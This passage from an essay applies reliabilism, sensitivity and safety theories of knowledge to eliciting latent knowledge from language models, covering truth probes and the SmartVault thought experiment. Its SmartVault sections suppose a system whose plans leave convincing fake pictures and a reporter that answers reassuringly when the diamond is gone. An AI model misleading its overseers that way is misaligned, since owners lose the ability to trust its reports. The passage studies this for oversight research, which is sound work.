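A language model may be in a similar position. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information a model contains, information it uses when deciding which conclusions to keep, and information it can use when assessing its own reasoning. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues, who trained a probe to separate a model's correct answers from its errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answers were true scored 0.74. These scores are for one model on one set of questions, and the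 probes transferred poorly to other sets. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* similarly found that models had only limited ability to report what drove their decisions.

Agolli gives a numerical example of why this could matter. A reviewer warns a model that 1,000 of its conclusions rest on bad reasoning, and is right about 900 of them. An internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and for 45 of the 900 unsound ones. A model that keeps only the conclusions with the signal keeps 140, of which 68% are sound. The model's self-assessment, which has access only to the reviewer's record and not to the signal, would reject all 1,000. Agolli says that nobody has yet shown that a real model works this way. The model in the example believes the conclusions it keeps, so this is not knowledge without belief, but asking the model whether its conclusions were justified would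 miss the information in the signal.

Information that a model merely contains is a weaker candidate for knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow does not know anything. They think a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world, because the picture's function is to help with prediction. Training that rewards truthful answers could change this. Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument that a system built to predict text cannot know anything. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still track the truth in some areas.

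The predictor in the SmartVault learned only to predict video, so by Hofweber and colleagues' standard it may have no beliefs about the diamond. If knowing requires believing, it would have no knowledge of the diamond either. The diamond's owner would still want the predictor's information about it, which is a good reason for ELK to use a less demanding notion of belief.

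## Reliability, or being right often enough

If ELK can use a loose notion of belief, some other condition has to rule out lucky guesses. In reliabilism, that condition is that a reliable process produced the belief. The believer doesn't have to give reasons, so this condition is easier to apply to a language model than one that requires reflection.

### From Ramsey to Goldman

In 1931 Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. David Armstrong compared beliefs to thermometer readings in 1973. Given the laws of nature, a good thermometer reads 20 degrees only when the temperature is 20 degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong held that a belief not based on inference is knowledge if its properties guarantee its truth in the same way.

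*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) bases justification on reliability. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A process here is a type of causal sequence that leads from an input, such as light reaching the eye, to a belief. Inference needs a slightly different rule, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. An inferential process must yield mostly true conclusions when its premises are true, and the premises must themselves be justified.

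The share of true beliefs required for reliability is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it below 100% but well above 50%. A reliably formed belief can therefore be false, so a reliabilist theory of knowledge has to require truth separately.

Reliability also depends on the world outside the believer. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, points out that vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even if people's eyes were as good as they are now. Likewise, the weather model in case D performs the same computation before and after the gauge jams, so nobody could discover the change in its reliability from its activations alone. They would have to compare its answers with the weather.

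### The clairvoyant and the implanted thermometer

Two well-known objections describe people who are reliable but have no reason to think so. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Keith Lehrer's Truetemp has a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. A surgeon implanted it without telling him. BonJour and Lehrer think neither man's belief is justified, although both come from reliable processes.

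Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against his power. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out right. Beddor tests this reply by imagining a clairvoyant baby who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to gather such evidence, and Beddor is inclined to think the belief is justified. But the reply relies on the notion of evidence, which reliabilists then have to explain without assuming what they set out to explain.

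Jack Lyons instead restricts which processes can justify a belief. For beliefs that don't rest on inference, the process must belong to a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, which rules out Truetemp's implant. Beddor's counterexample is an alien from a naturally clairvoyant species who is born without the power but gains it from radioactive waste an hour later. Her beliefs seem just as justified as her relatives'.

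A language model is in some ways like Truetemp, since it may have no information about how often its own processes are right. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that such models have something close to reliabilist justification but lack the reflective kind. That lack matters less for ELK than for a theory of justification. Truetemp has no reason to trust his thoughts about the temperature, but the surgeon knows how accurate the device is and could sensibly use him as a thermometer. The SmartVault's owner would like to be in the surgeon's position, but can check the model only on easy questions, whereas the surgeon can check the device against another thermometer.

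### Measuring the reliability of an internal state

For a model, reliability can be written as a conditional probability. Let *m* be a process inside the model and *D* a distribution of inputs, such as the questions that users will ask. Then

R(*m*, *D*) = P(the state is true | *m* formed it on an input drawn from *D*)

To estimate R, researchers can draw inputs from *D*, keep those on which *m* operates, and count how often the resulting state is true. If it is true for 90% of 400 kept inputs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The choice of *m* and *D* can change the estimate by much more than that.

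Case B shows why *D* matters. A model that leans towards "yes" on every question about obscure villages is right exactly when the answer is "yes". It is therefore 80% reliable on a set where four in five answers are "yes", but 50% reliable on a balanced set, where leaning towards "yes" gives it no advantage.

It does not help with case D. Relying on the gauge has nearly always given the right answer over the station's whole history, but since the gauge jammed, it has done so only on calm days. Philosophers face the same choice of which conditions to count when they imagine a person whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Perception is unreliable in her world, but many people still find her beliefs justified. One response is to measure reliability only under conditions that are normal for the process. By that standard the weather model remains reliable, which fits the intuition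 that the fault lies with the gauge, but anyone planning to fly a kite needs to know how reliable the model is while the gauge is jammed.

R measures global reliability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for reliability across many uses of a process. Sensitivity and safety are local because they concern situations related to the particular one at hand.

### The generality problem

Choosing *m* is harder. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that leads her to believe a maple is nearby can be described as vision, as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the window is solid. All three descriptions are correct, but the types of process they describe differ widely in reliability.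 Without a rule for choosing among them, reliabilism does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the description, since otherwise a reliabilist could pick whichever one gave the desired verdict in each case. They compare this to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and deciding which type is suitable after seeing the result. The rule must also give plausible verdicts without relying on another theory, as it would if it counted "belief based on adequate evidence" as a process.

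The same problem arises for a language model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin. Suppose that, as in case C, its state about a capital city is right 95% of the time for textbook wordings and 60% of the time for other wordings. There are at least three ways to describe the process:

- **The whole network.** Its reliability is an average over everything in *D*, which may include arithmetic and law as well as capitals.
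- **Recall of capital cities.** Its reliability depends on how often users choose a textbook wording. If nine inputs in ten are textbook wordings, it is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If only one in ten is, it is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%.
- **Recall of capital cities in textbook wordings.** Its reliability is 95%, however often users choose other wordings.

If *q* is the share of textbook wordings, recall of capital cities has a reliability of 60% + 35% × *q*. Reliability reaches a threshold of 90% only if *q* is at least 86%. The same model could therefore pass a test made up of textbook questions but fall short once people asked in their own words.

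Narrower descriptions do not solve the problem. The narrowest describes the exact computation the model performs on one prompt. Apart from small numerical differences, a model with fixed weights produces the same state every time it reads that prompt. R is then 100% if the state is true and 0% if it is false, so even the lucky guess in case B counts as perfectly reliable.

Conee and Feldman describe a similar case involving a person. Jones counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that many notches, this particular process always gives the right answer. But the method is nonsense, and reliabilism was supposed to exclude it.

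### Proposed solutions

Some reliabilists look for the right description in ordinary language. The philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the crime series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* in which a character reached a conclusion, and asked how the character had formed the belief. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. Participants' judgements of how reliable the process was also correlated strongly with other participants' judgements of how justified the belief was. This suggests that people classify each other's thinking in similar ways, but it gives weaker support for applying the same verbs to a model, since "remembering" may not correspond to any single process inside it.

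Lyons instead draws on cognitive science to define the relevant process as the complete algorithm that led to the belief, together with the factors that systematically affect how it runs, such as lighting and attention. James Beebe had earlier suggested a different rule based on algorithms, but Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that it either fails to pick out a single process or picks one so narrow that being reliable is the same as being right.

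Another response, from Bishop, is that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories must explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence, and that any such explanation would also solve the problem. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, replies that Comesaña's solution fails and that theories based on evidence have no parallel problem. Whoever is right, anyone who wants to test a model still has to choose a process.

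Goldman later questioned whether we need to identify a single process. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. Judging by track record in this way works well for a user who keeps asking a model the same kind of question. But Geraldine's record in the gym would not show how well she shoots outdoors in the wind, and ELK is closer to that situation.

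### Whether a model's mechanisms settle the choice

Researchers can examine a language model much more closely than a brain. They can record all its activations, change some of them, and run it again on the same input. They could test whether two questions about Germany's capital depend on the same components. Shared components would be a reason to treat both as one process. If the textbook wording merely triggers a memorised phrase, the two should count as separate processes. Such tests are a better basis for choosing *m* than the researchers' convenience.

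The mechanism probably won't single out one process, though. Conee and Feldman give the example of a pot of water coming to the boil at sea level, which can also be described as water boiling or as a liquid boiling. All three descriptions are physically accurate. Similarly, the components that retrieve Berlin might also retrieve other capitals, and perhaps currencies, so the mechanism could justify any of these groupings.

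*D* depends on what the user wants to rely on the model for, and the mechanism doesn't determine that either. Conee and Feldman reject the idea that context can solve the problem for a general theory of justification, but ELK doesn't need such a theory. A developer can state which process and which inputs a reliability figure covers, and a user can check whether those inputs resemble their own questions. On this approach, the claim "the model knows the capitals of Europe" is incomplete until someone specifies the wordings of the questions.

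### How well truth representations hold up

Haller and colleagues, whose study of October 2025 found that probes work less well on unusual text, measured how unusual a text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For one model with public training data, perplexity was lower when the statements' six-token sequences were more common in that data.

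The researchers fitted a line relating the probe's separation score to perplexity. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The slope measures how fast the score declines, not how low it gets. On short factual statements, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about −0.45 with either probe. The score declined faster, with a slope of −0.64, when the researchers asked the model itself whether each statement was correct.

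Other models varied widely. With the neural-network probe, the slope on these statements ranged from −0.07 for Google's Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, neither Gemma model showed a clear decline with that probe.

When the researchers kept only the exam questions that the 8B model had answered correctly in their original wording, the scores started higher but fell about as fast as with all the questions, a result close to case C.

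The subject of the questions also made a difference:

| Subject | Score on original text | Slope | Length relative to sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 1.0 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 1.2 |
| High school geography | 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.9 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 10.7 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 1.0 |

These differences do not necessarily reflect how well the model learned each subject. The history and medicine questions were much longer, which may explain why their scores fell so steeply. Virology looks robust only because its score was close to the chance level of 0.5 from the start.

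Resemblance to training text does not fully explain the drops in scores either. Translating statements into French or Spanish lowered the scores considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Subjects whose original questions had lower perplexity were not consistently more robust.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (June 2025). They trained probes on simple statements and tested them on other kinds of text without retraining. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes carried over to sentences that join two claims with "and" or "or", to exam and trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. Putting false examples in the prompt made little difference on the exam questions. When the researchers gave the model random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for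 the trained model. The probes were therefore picking up something the model had learned.

However, Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as success. One of their experiments produced a useful but modest result. They sampled answers to trivia questions, of which 55% were right, and kept those that the probe classified as true. This left 80% of the answers, of which 64% were right, so the probe let through nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

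The two studies are compatible because they used different distributions *D* and different standards. Bao and colleagues mostly changed the logical form or the task and kept the text clean, whereas Haller and colleagues mostly made the text itself unusual. A score that fell from 0.96 to 0.75 would be a serious decline by one study's standard and a success by the other's.

### Unreliable states and unreliable probes

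A probe can give a wrong reading either because the model's state is false or because the probe misreads it. Suppose the state is true in a share R of cases, and the probe misreads it in a share *e*, regardless of whether it is true. Then the probe's reading is right in a share

*A* = R(1 − *e*) + (1 − R)*e*

of cases, since a misreading of a false state happens to give the right answer. If R is 95% and *e* is 10%, *A* is 86%. But *A* would also be 86% if the state were right 86% of the time and the probe never misread it. The accuracy of the readings cannot distinguish an unreliable probe from an unreliable state.

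Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered text, which helps show whether a failure comes from the old probe or from the model's state. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information is still in the state, but the old probe was reading the wrong part of it. If the new probe also fails, the problem is more likely to be in the state itself, though this isn't certain. Haller and colleagues read the altered statements only at the last token, and from the layer that had worked best for the original ones, so the information could have been elsewhere.

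Probe scores for Llama 3.1 70B fell much faster than those for the 8B model, but the larger model's own judgements of the short statements declined more slowly, with a slope of −0.37 compared with −0.64. A probe on a larger model has more weights to fit from the same number of statements, so part of the decline in probe scores may come from the probe rather than the model.

Negation shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. In Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments, probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the models, because transfer to negated statements improved with the models' ability. It failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but worked on four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Haller and colleagues think the probes were at fault, because new probes separated true negated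 statements from false ones as well as they had separated the original statements.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent whether negated statements are true, but for some topics it may do so along a different direction in its activations. If a belief only has to carry the information, the model's internal state qualifies, and the fault lies with the old probe. The model falls short, however, of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, which requires the same way of reading a belief to work everywhere.

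To train a new probe, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. They can label misspelled sentences about capital cities, but not the questions that make ELK necessary. For those questions, the owner has to use a probe trained on easier ones and hope it still works. Bao and colleagues add that their probes may partly track what people widely believe. Such beliefs are usually true on questions people can check, so a state that follows human opinion could have nearly the same measured reliability as one that follows the facts.

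## Sensitivity, or changing when the facts change

We can tell a state that follows the facts from one that follows human opinion only when people are wrong about the facts. Sensitivity requires knowledge to follow the facts, so a subject knows a claim only if the subject would not believe it by the same method if it were false.

A belief can be reliable without being sensitive. Suppose 95 out of 100 days at a weather station are calm, and a model represents every day as calm. Its beliefs are true 95% of the time. But it would have represented a calm day the same way if the day had been windy, so even its true beliefs are insensitive.

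### Dretske's conclusive reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an early version of the idea in *Conclusive Reasons* (1971). He argued that to know P, a person must believe P for a reason R that would not hold unless P were true. Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism* that R has to exclude error only given the laws of nature and the person's actual circumstances. R therefore doesn't have to prove P. For example, a properly working fuel gauge that shows petrol in the tank gives the driver a conclusive reason to believe there is some.

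A belief can be very likely to be true without being knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from an urn with 99 pink balls and one green one can reasonably believe, before looking, that it is pink. But they don't know that it is pink, because they would have the same evidence if it were green.

A causal link between the fact and the belief is not enough for knowledge either. In another of Dretske's cases, a person sees lava and correctly concludes that a certain mountain erupted. If it had not, a neighbouring mountain would have erupted and left the same lava. The eruption caused the person's belief, but Dretske holds that they do not know which mountain erupted. By this standard, tracing a model's internal state back to the fact that caused it would not show that the model knows the fact.

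### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged version of a text from 1981, adds two conditions to true belief:

- ¬p □→ ¬B(p): if p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- p □→ B(p): if p were true, S would believe that p.

Here ¬ means "not", B(p) means that S believes p, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". A common way to evaluate a □→ statement is to consider only the situations most like the actual one in which the first part is true, and check whether the second part is also true in them. Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity* that Nozick called the conditions variation and adherence, and that philosophers now usually reserve the word "sensitivity" for variation.

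Adherence requires more than that p is true and S believes it. S must also believe p in nearby situations where p is still true but other things are different. In an example Nozick borrows from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed, and later all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick thinks this person does not know that the dictator is dead, because they would have believed the denials if they had seen them. A language model would be in the same position if its training text happened to include the first reports but none of the denials.

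### Why the method matters

Nozick's own example shows that the conditions must also specify the method used to form the belief. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. She would believe he was well either way, yet she surely knows it when she sees him. The solution is to ask what she would believe if he were not well and she used the same method, looking at him.

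Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, writes the variation condition with the method M included:

(¬p and S uses M to settle whether p) □→ S does not believe p through M

This version includes the method in both halves of the conditional, which affects the verdict. In *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, Zhao (2025) changes the story so that the grandmother's eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one. If the method appears only in the second half, her belief still passes. If her grandson were ill, she would hear from the family instead of seeing him, so she would not form a false belief by looking. But she is right only by luck. Putting the method in the first half gives the correct verdict, because we must then imagine her looking at a sick grandson.

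A model with a search tool can resemble the grandmother. Suppose it reads on a shop's website that the shop is open today. If the shop were closed and the website down, the model would fall back on its training and still represent the shop as open. By Nozick's standard, it can still know that the shop is open when it has read the website. To tell whether the model knows, a user who sees only the answer "open" would need to know which method it used.

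### Facts learned in training

A language model learns about most facts through text, so its state is sensitive to such a fact only if the text depends on the fact and the state depends on the text. If Germany had kept its capital in Bonn after reunification, newspapers and encyclopedias would have said so, and a model trained on them would presumably have represented Bonn as the capital. The model's belief in case A, that Paris is in France, is sensitive in the same way.

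The lucky guess in case B is not sensitive, since the model would have leaned towards "yes" wherever the village was. In case C, the model recalls Germany's capital only in familiar wording. This case passes the variation test, because the familiar sentences would have named a different city if the capital were different. It fails adherence if the method includes answering in other wordings, since the model then gets the capital wrong even though it hasn't changed.

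Researchers can't change which city became Germany's capital, but they can change the text a model learns from. They could write documents that consistently describe Bonn as the capital, continue training the model on them, and use a probe to check whether its internal state changes. A change would show that the state depends on the text, but not that the text depends on the facts, since Berlin would still be the capital. If a small batch of false documents were enough to remove a true belief, that would also suggest the model does poorly on adherence. Even a large batch would be a poor imitation of a world where Bonn had remained the capital, because in that world everything written about embassies and parliament would be consistent with Bonn being the capital.

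Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly to make it give a different answer. This can help show how the model stores a fact, but it provides little evidence about sensitivity because it bypasses the process by which the model would have learned a different fact.

Comparing similar models trained on text up to different dates comes closer. If a country elects a new president between the two dates, the models should represent different people as president. The fact itself has changed, so the comparison tests the text as well as the model. However, other differences between the models may affect the result.

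Facts that change after training pose a different problem. Suppose a model's training text ends in June, and it represents Anna Berg as the mayor of a town. In September she is still the mayor, so the belief is true. But if it were false, the most likely reason would be that she had left office over the summer, and the model would still represent her as the mayor. The belief that Berg is the mayor now is therefore insensitive, whereas the belief that she was the mayor in June may well be sensitive. A probe trained on undated sentences cannot distinguish the two beliefs.

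### Facts given in the prompt

The test is much easier when the information is in the prompt. Researchers can prepare pairs of weather reports that are identical except that one gives a wind speed of zero and the other 40 km/h. They then measure how often the model's state represents the day as calm when given the first report, which estimates adherence, and how often it stops doing so when given the second, which estimates variation. In medical statistics, "sensitivity" means something closer to adherence, and "specificity" corresponds to variation.

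The pairs need a control. If every windy report also contains an unusual word, the state may respond to the word instead of the wind. Researchers can check this by changing the wording while keeping the reported weather the same.

Even a perfect score shows only that the state depends on the prompt, and the prompt may not depend on the world, which is the problem in case D.

### The jammed gauge, step by step

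On the calm day after the gauge jams, the test goes as follows:

1. The model represents the day as windless, and it is.
2. In the nearest situation where this is false, the wind is blowing. The gauge is still jammed, since a change in the weather would not repair it.
3. The model uses the same method as before, which is to rely on the gauge.
4. The gauge reads "no wind", so the model still represents the day as windless.

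The model's belief is therefore true but insensitive. It passes adherence, because the model would also have represented other calm days as windless.

A calculation shows why changing the prompt would not reveal the fault. Suppose the model's state matches the gauge reading 99% of the time, and let *f* be the chance that the gauge reads "no wind" on a windy day. The chance that the model represents a windy day as calm is then

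0.99*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

The chance is about 3% if the gauge works and *f* is 2%, but it rises to 99% once the gauge has jammed and *f* is 100%. An experiment that changed the reading in the prompt would show 99% agreement in both cases, so someone has to compare the state with a separate measurement of the wind to discover the problem.

In the version by Friedl and colleagues, the model knows about the jam, and the sensitivity of its belief depends on the other evidence it uses. If the temperature and rainfall usually differ on windy days, the model may detect when the wind is blowing. If it relies only on most days being calm, it would believe there was no wind even in a gale. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so "no wind" would be honest even then, which shows that an honest and well-informed answer can be insensitive.

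### The tampered camera

Suppose someone has tampered with the SmartVault's camera so subtly that no observer could tell. If the picture and the system's actions stay the same, a human simulator answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there, even if it is gone. A direct translator's answer changes with the diamond, provided that the predictor's state changes too. If that state stops tracking the diamond after the theft, the translator's answer is no more sensitive than the simulator's.

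Whether the simulator's "yes" is sensitive is less obvious on a normal night, when the diamond is safe and the camera works, because it depends on the nearest alternative in which the diamond is gone. If that alternative is a burglar who leaves the pedestal empty, the camera would show this and the simulator would answer "no", so its actual "yes" is sensitive. If it is a thief who leaves a perfect fake, the simulator would still answer "yes", so its answer is insensitive. Nozick makes the same point about fake barns, which prevent a driver from knowing that a real barn is a barn if they are scattered around the area, but not if they are all in another country.

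There is some reason to expect the perfect fake to be a nearby possibility, even if ordinary burglars never fake anything. The system chooses plans by their predicted video, so it would reject one that let a burglar leave an empty pedestal in view. Any plan it carried out that lost the diamond would therefore probably leave a convincing picture.

Testing for sensitivity requires pairs of scenes that look the same but have different explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists several ways a reassuring picture could mislead people: the data may not come from the camera, the camera's photodetectors may have failed, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture. Researchers could simulate such pairs and check whether the model's state differs between them. This would test the model's sensitivity to the kinds of tampering they thought of, but not to other kinds.

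### The closure objection

The best-known objection is that sensitivity conflicts with a plausible principle called closure. If someone knows p and comes to believe q by competently inferring it from p, then they know q. Nozick accepted the conflict. He knows he is sitting in Jerusalem, because if he were not, he would be standing up or in a nearby town and would believe that instead. His sitting in Jerusalem implies that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while scientists feed him the experience of sitting in Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe he was not, so by his account he does not know that he isn't.

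Dretske defended the same result by comparing "knows" with "regrets". McBride (2017), in *Conclusive Reasons*, gives the example of Sam, who regrets drinking ten beers and knows that this involved drinking some alcohol, but need not regret drinking some alcohol. The comparison shows that attitudes do not always carry over to known consequences. But it doesn't show that knowledge behaves like regret, and we do seem to gain knowledge by inference.

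The conflict also arises in ordinary cases. Baumann cites a case in which someone reads 37°C on a thermometer that is reliable only between 0°C and 100°C and infers that the temperature is not below −40°C. That belief may be insensitive, because the thermometer could also read 37°C in extreme cold. An elicitation method that reported only sensitive beliefs might then report that the temperature was 37°C but not that it was above −40°C.

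The result is less absurd for the SmartVault. In a place where nobody fakes pictures, a model that relies entirely on the camera might sensitively believe that the diamond is on the pedestal. It would still have no way to tell whether the picture was fake, and it would mislead the owner if it inferred from the diamond's presence that the picture was real and offered that as reassurance. Whether or not closure holds for knowledge, the owner would want to know which claims the model could detect to be false.

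Claims that combine two parts create another difficulty. John Hawthorne points out that a headache can be a conclusive reason for believing "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat". The smallest change that would make this claim false is removing the headache, which would also remove the reason. McBride responds by requiring the reason to depend on each part separately. Researchers should require the same of a model's internal states. Otherwise, a state that represents "the lights are on and the diamond is in the vault" as true might pass a test merely because it changes when someone switches off the lights.

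### The red barn

Saul Kripke objected with the example of a region where people have put up fake barns in every colour except red, because red barns cannot be faked. Someone there sees a real red barn. If no red barn were there, they would not believe that one was, so their belief that there is a red barn is sensitive. But if no barn were there, they might see a white fake and believe it was a barn. They would therefore know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn, which seems absurd.

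One reply is that the person inferred "there is a barn" from "there is a red barn". Someone looking at a white fake could use this method only if they misjudged its colour, so the belief is sensitive after all. Baumann thinks this reply depends on how the method is described. If the method is "recognising barns by their shape", the belief is insensitive again, so sensitivity faces the generality problem too. With a language model, researchers could at least check whether colour plays any part in the computation that produces the belief.

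### The rubbish chute

Ernest Sosa's objection concerns ordinary predictions. Ernie drops a bag down his building's rubbish chute and soon believes it is in the basement. The chute has never failed, and it works this time. Most people would say he knows where the bag is. But if the bag were not in the basement, it would probably have snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still believe it had arrived. If sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, Ernie doesn't know where the bag is, and neither does anyone who relies on similar reasoning know about things they have not observed.

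The model that believes Anna Berg is still the mayor is in Ernie's position. It believes this because mayors seldom leave office in any given summer. Calling this ignorance seems too strict if the town has a stable government, though a user would want to know that the model had no recent information.

One way to defend sensitivity is to say that Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. This fits Dretske's treatment of the urn, but it gives up much everyday knowledge. Another way is to let the imagined situation differ further back in time. If the most likely reason for the bag not being in the basement is that Ernie never dropped it, he would not believe it was there. This helps with some predictions but not all. Someone who has seen many black ravens may predict that the next will be black, and they would have the same evidence and make the same prediction if it were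 an albino.

Zhao argues that moving the method within the conditional does not solve the problem. If the method is in the first half, we have to imagine that Ernie dropped the bag and it snagged, so his belief fails the condition. Putting the method only in the second half lets through lucky beliefs, like that of the grandmother with poor eyesight.

### Roush's probabilistic version

Demski's proposal to read Nozick's conditions as conditional probabilities has a counterpart in philosophy. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, says that a person tracks p if

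P(¬b(p) | ¬p) > s and P(b(p) | p) > t

where b(p) means that the person believes p. The thresholds s and t are above 0.5 for any sensible judge, and depend on how bad each kind of error would be. The SmartVault's owner would presumably set s very high, since missing a theft is worse than a false alarm.

Using probabilities avoids having to decide which situation is nearest. Roush imagines a cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and then looks exactly like it. A world with this ray may be physically more similar to the actual one than a world in which landscapers cut the tree down and haul it away. But the ray is so improbable that it hardly affects the conditional probability, and therefore it does not prevent someone from knowing that the tree is there.

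On Roush's account, a person can also know a claim without tracking it if they infer it from other things they know. This restores closure, so someone who knows that the temperature is 37°C can also know that it is above −40°C. But errors can build up over a series of inferences. If each of five independent steps is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. According to Becker and Black, Roush now allows only one step of inference beyond what a person tracks.

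This fix has a drawback for ELK. A model that knows "the diamond is on the pedestal" can come to know "the picture is not a fake" in one step of inference, even if it could not recognise a fake. Critics have complained that Roush's account makes some knowledge too easy to get, and Roush offers a revised rule for inference in response. An owner worried about tampering would still do better to directly test the claim that the picture is not a fake.

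The probabilistic version may help Ernie. Suppose he takes out the rubbish on half of all evenings and the chute jams once in 10,000 uses. On almost every evening when no bag of his is in the basement, he has not dropped one, so he does not believe one is there. His probability of avoiding a false belief on these evenings is about 99.99%. But it falls to zero if one counts only those when he dropped a bag. Roush accepts that the probabilities are not fully defined until one has dealt with the generality problem.

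The same choice determines the result for the jammed gauge. Suppose the model recognised 970 of the 1,000 windy days when the station's gauge was working, and none of the 20 windy days since it jammed. The model has recognised 95% of windy days over the whole period, which might pass the owner's threshold, but 0% since the gauge jammed.

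## Safety, or not being easily wrong

Ernie's belief that his rubbish bag is in the basement is insensitive, because he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged in the chute. But the chute has never failed, so he was in little danger of being wrong. Sosa concluded that knowledge requires safety instead of sensitivity. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong in holding it.

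### Three versions of the condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares versions by Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard. On Sosa's version, a belief that p is safe if

B(p) □→ p

or in words, if S were to believe p, p would be true. Sensitivity is ¬p □→ ¬B(p). The two look equivalent, because "if A, then B" normally implies "if not B, then not A". That step, called contraposition, fails for counterfactuals. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Boris stays away from a party only because Olga is there, while Olga would go whether or not Boris did. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

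Ernie's case shows how safety differs from sensitivity. To test whether his belief is safe, we look at situations much like the actual one in which he believes the bag is in the basement, and check whether it is there. If the bag would snag only in unusual circumstances, it reaches the basement in all of them, and his belief is safe. To test for sensitivity, we have to consider what he would believe if the bag snagged, however unusual that would be.

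A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close situation she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her actual belief is not safe.

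On a common reading of counterfactuals, the closest situation to the actual one is itself, so every true belief would pass Sosa's test. Defenders of safety therefore look at a range of close situations. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any of them, while Pritchard allows a few, but none in the very closest.

Safety does not require the believer to have the belief in every close situation. Someone who sees a car coming might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead, and so have had no belief about the car. That possibility does not make the belief unsafe, although it could count against the belief on Nozick's adherence condition.

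In case D, where the gauge is jammed, the model's belief is normally unsafe because the wind could easily have blown that day. But if settled weather had made wind almost impossible for a week, the model could not easily have been wrong. Its belief would then be safe even though it came from a useless gauge.

Safety also fits better with closure. If Nozick could not easily have been in a tank on Alpha Centauri, his belief that he isn't in one is safe, even though he could not tell the difference. This is less welcome to the SmartVault's owner, because a model that cannot recognise fake pictures may still safely believe that tonight's picture is genuine, provided that no fake was a close possibility. One way to judge whether a fake was close is to look at the system's ranking of plans. If the second-ranked plan would have let a thief leave a fake, the model could easily have been wrong.

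### What makes a possibility close

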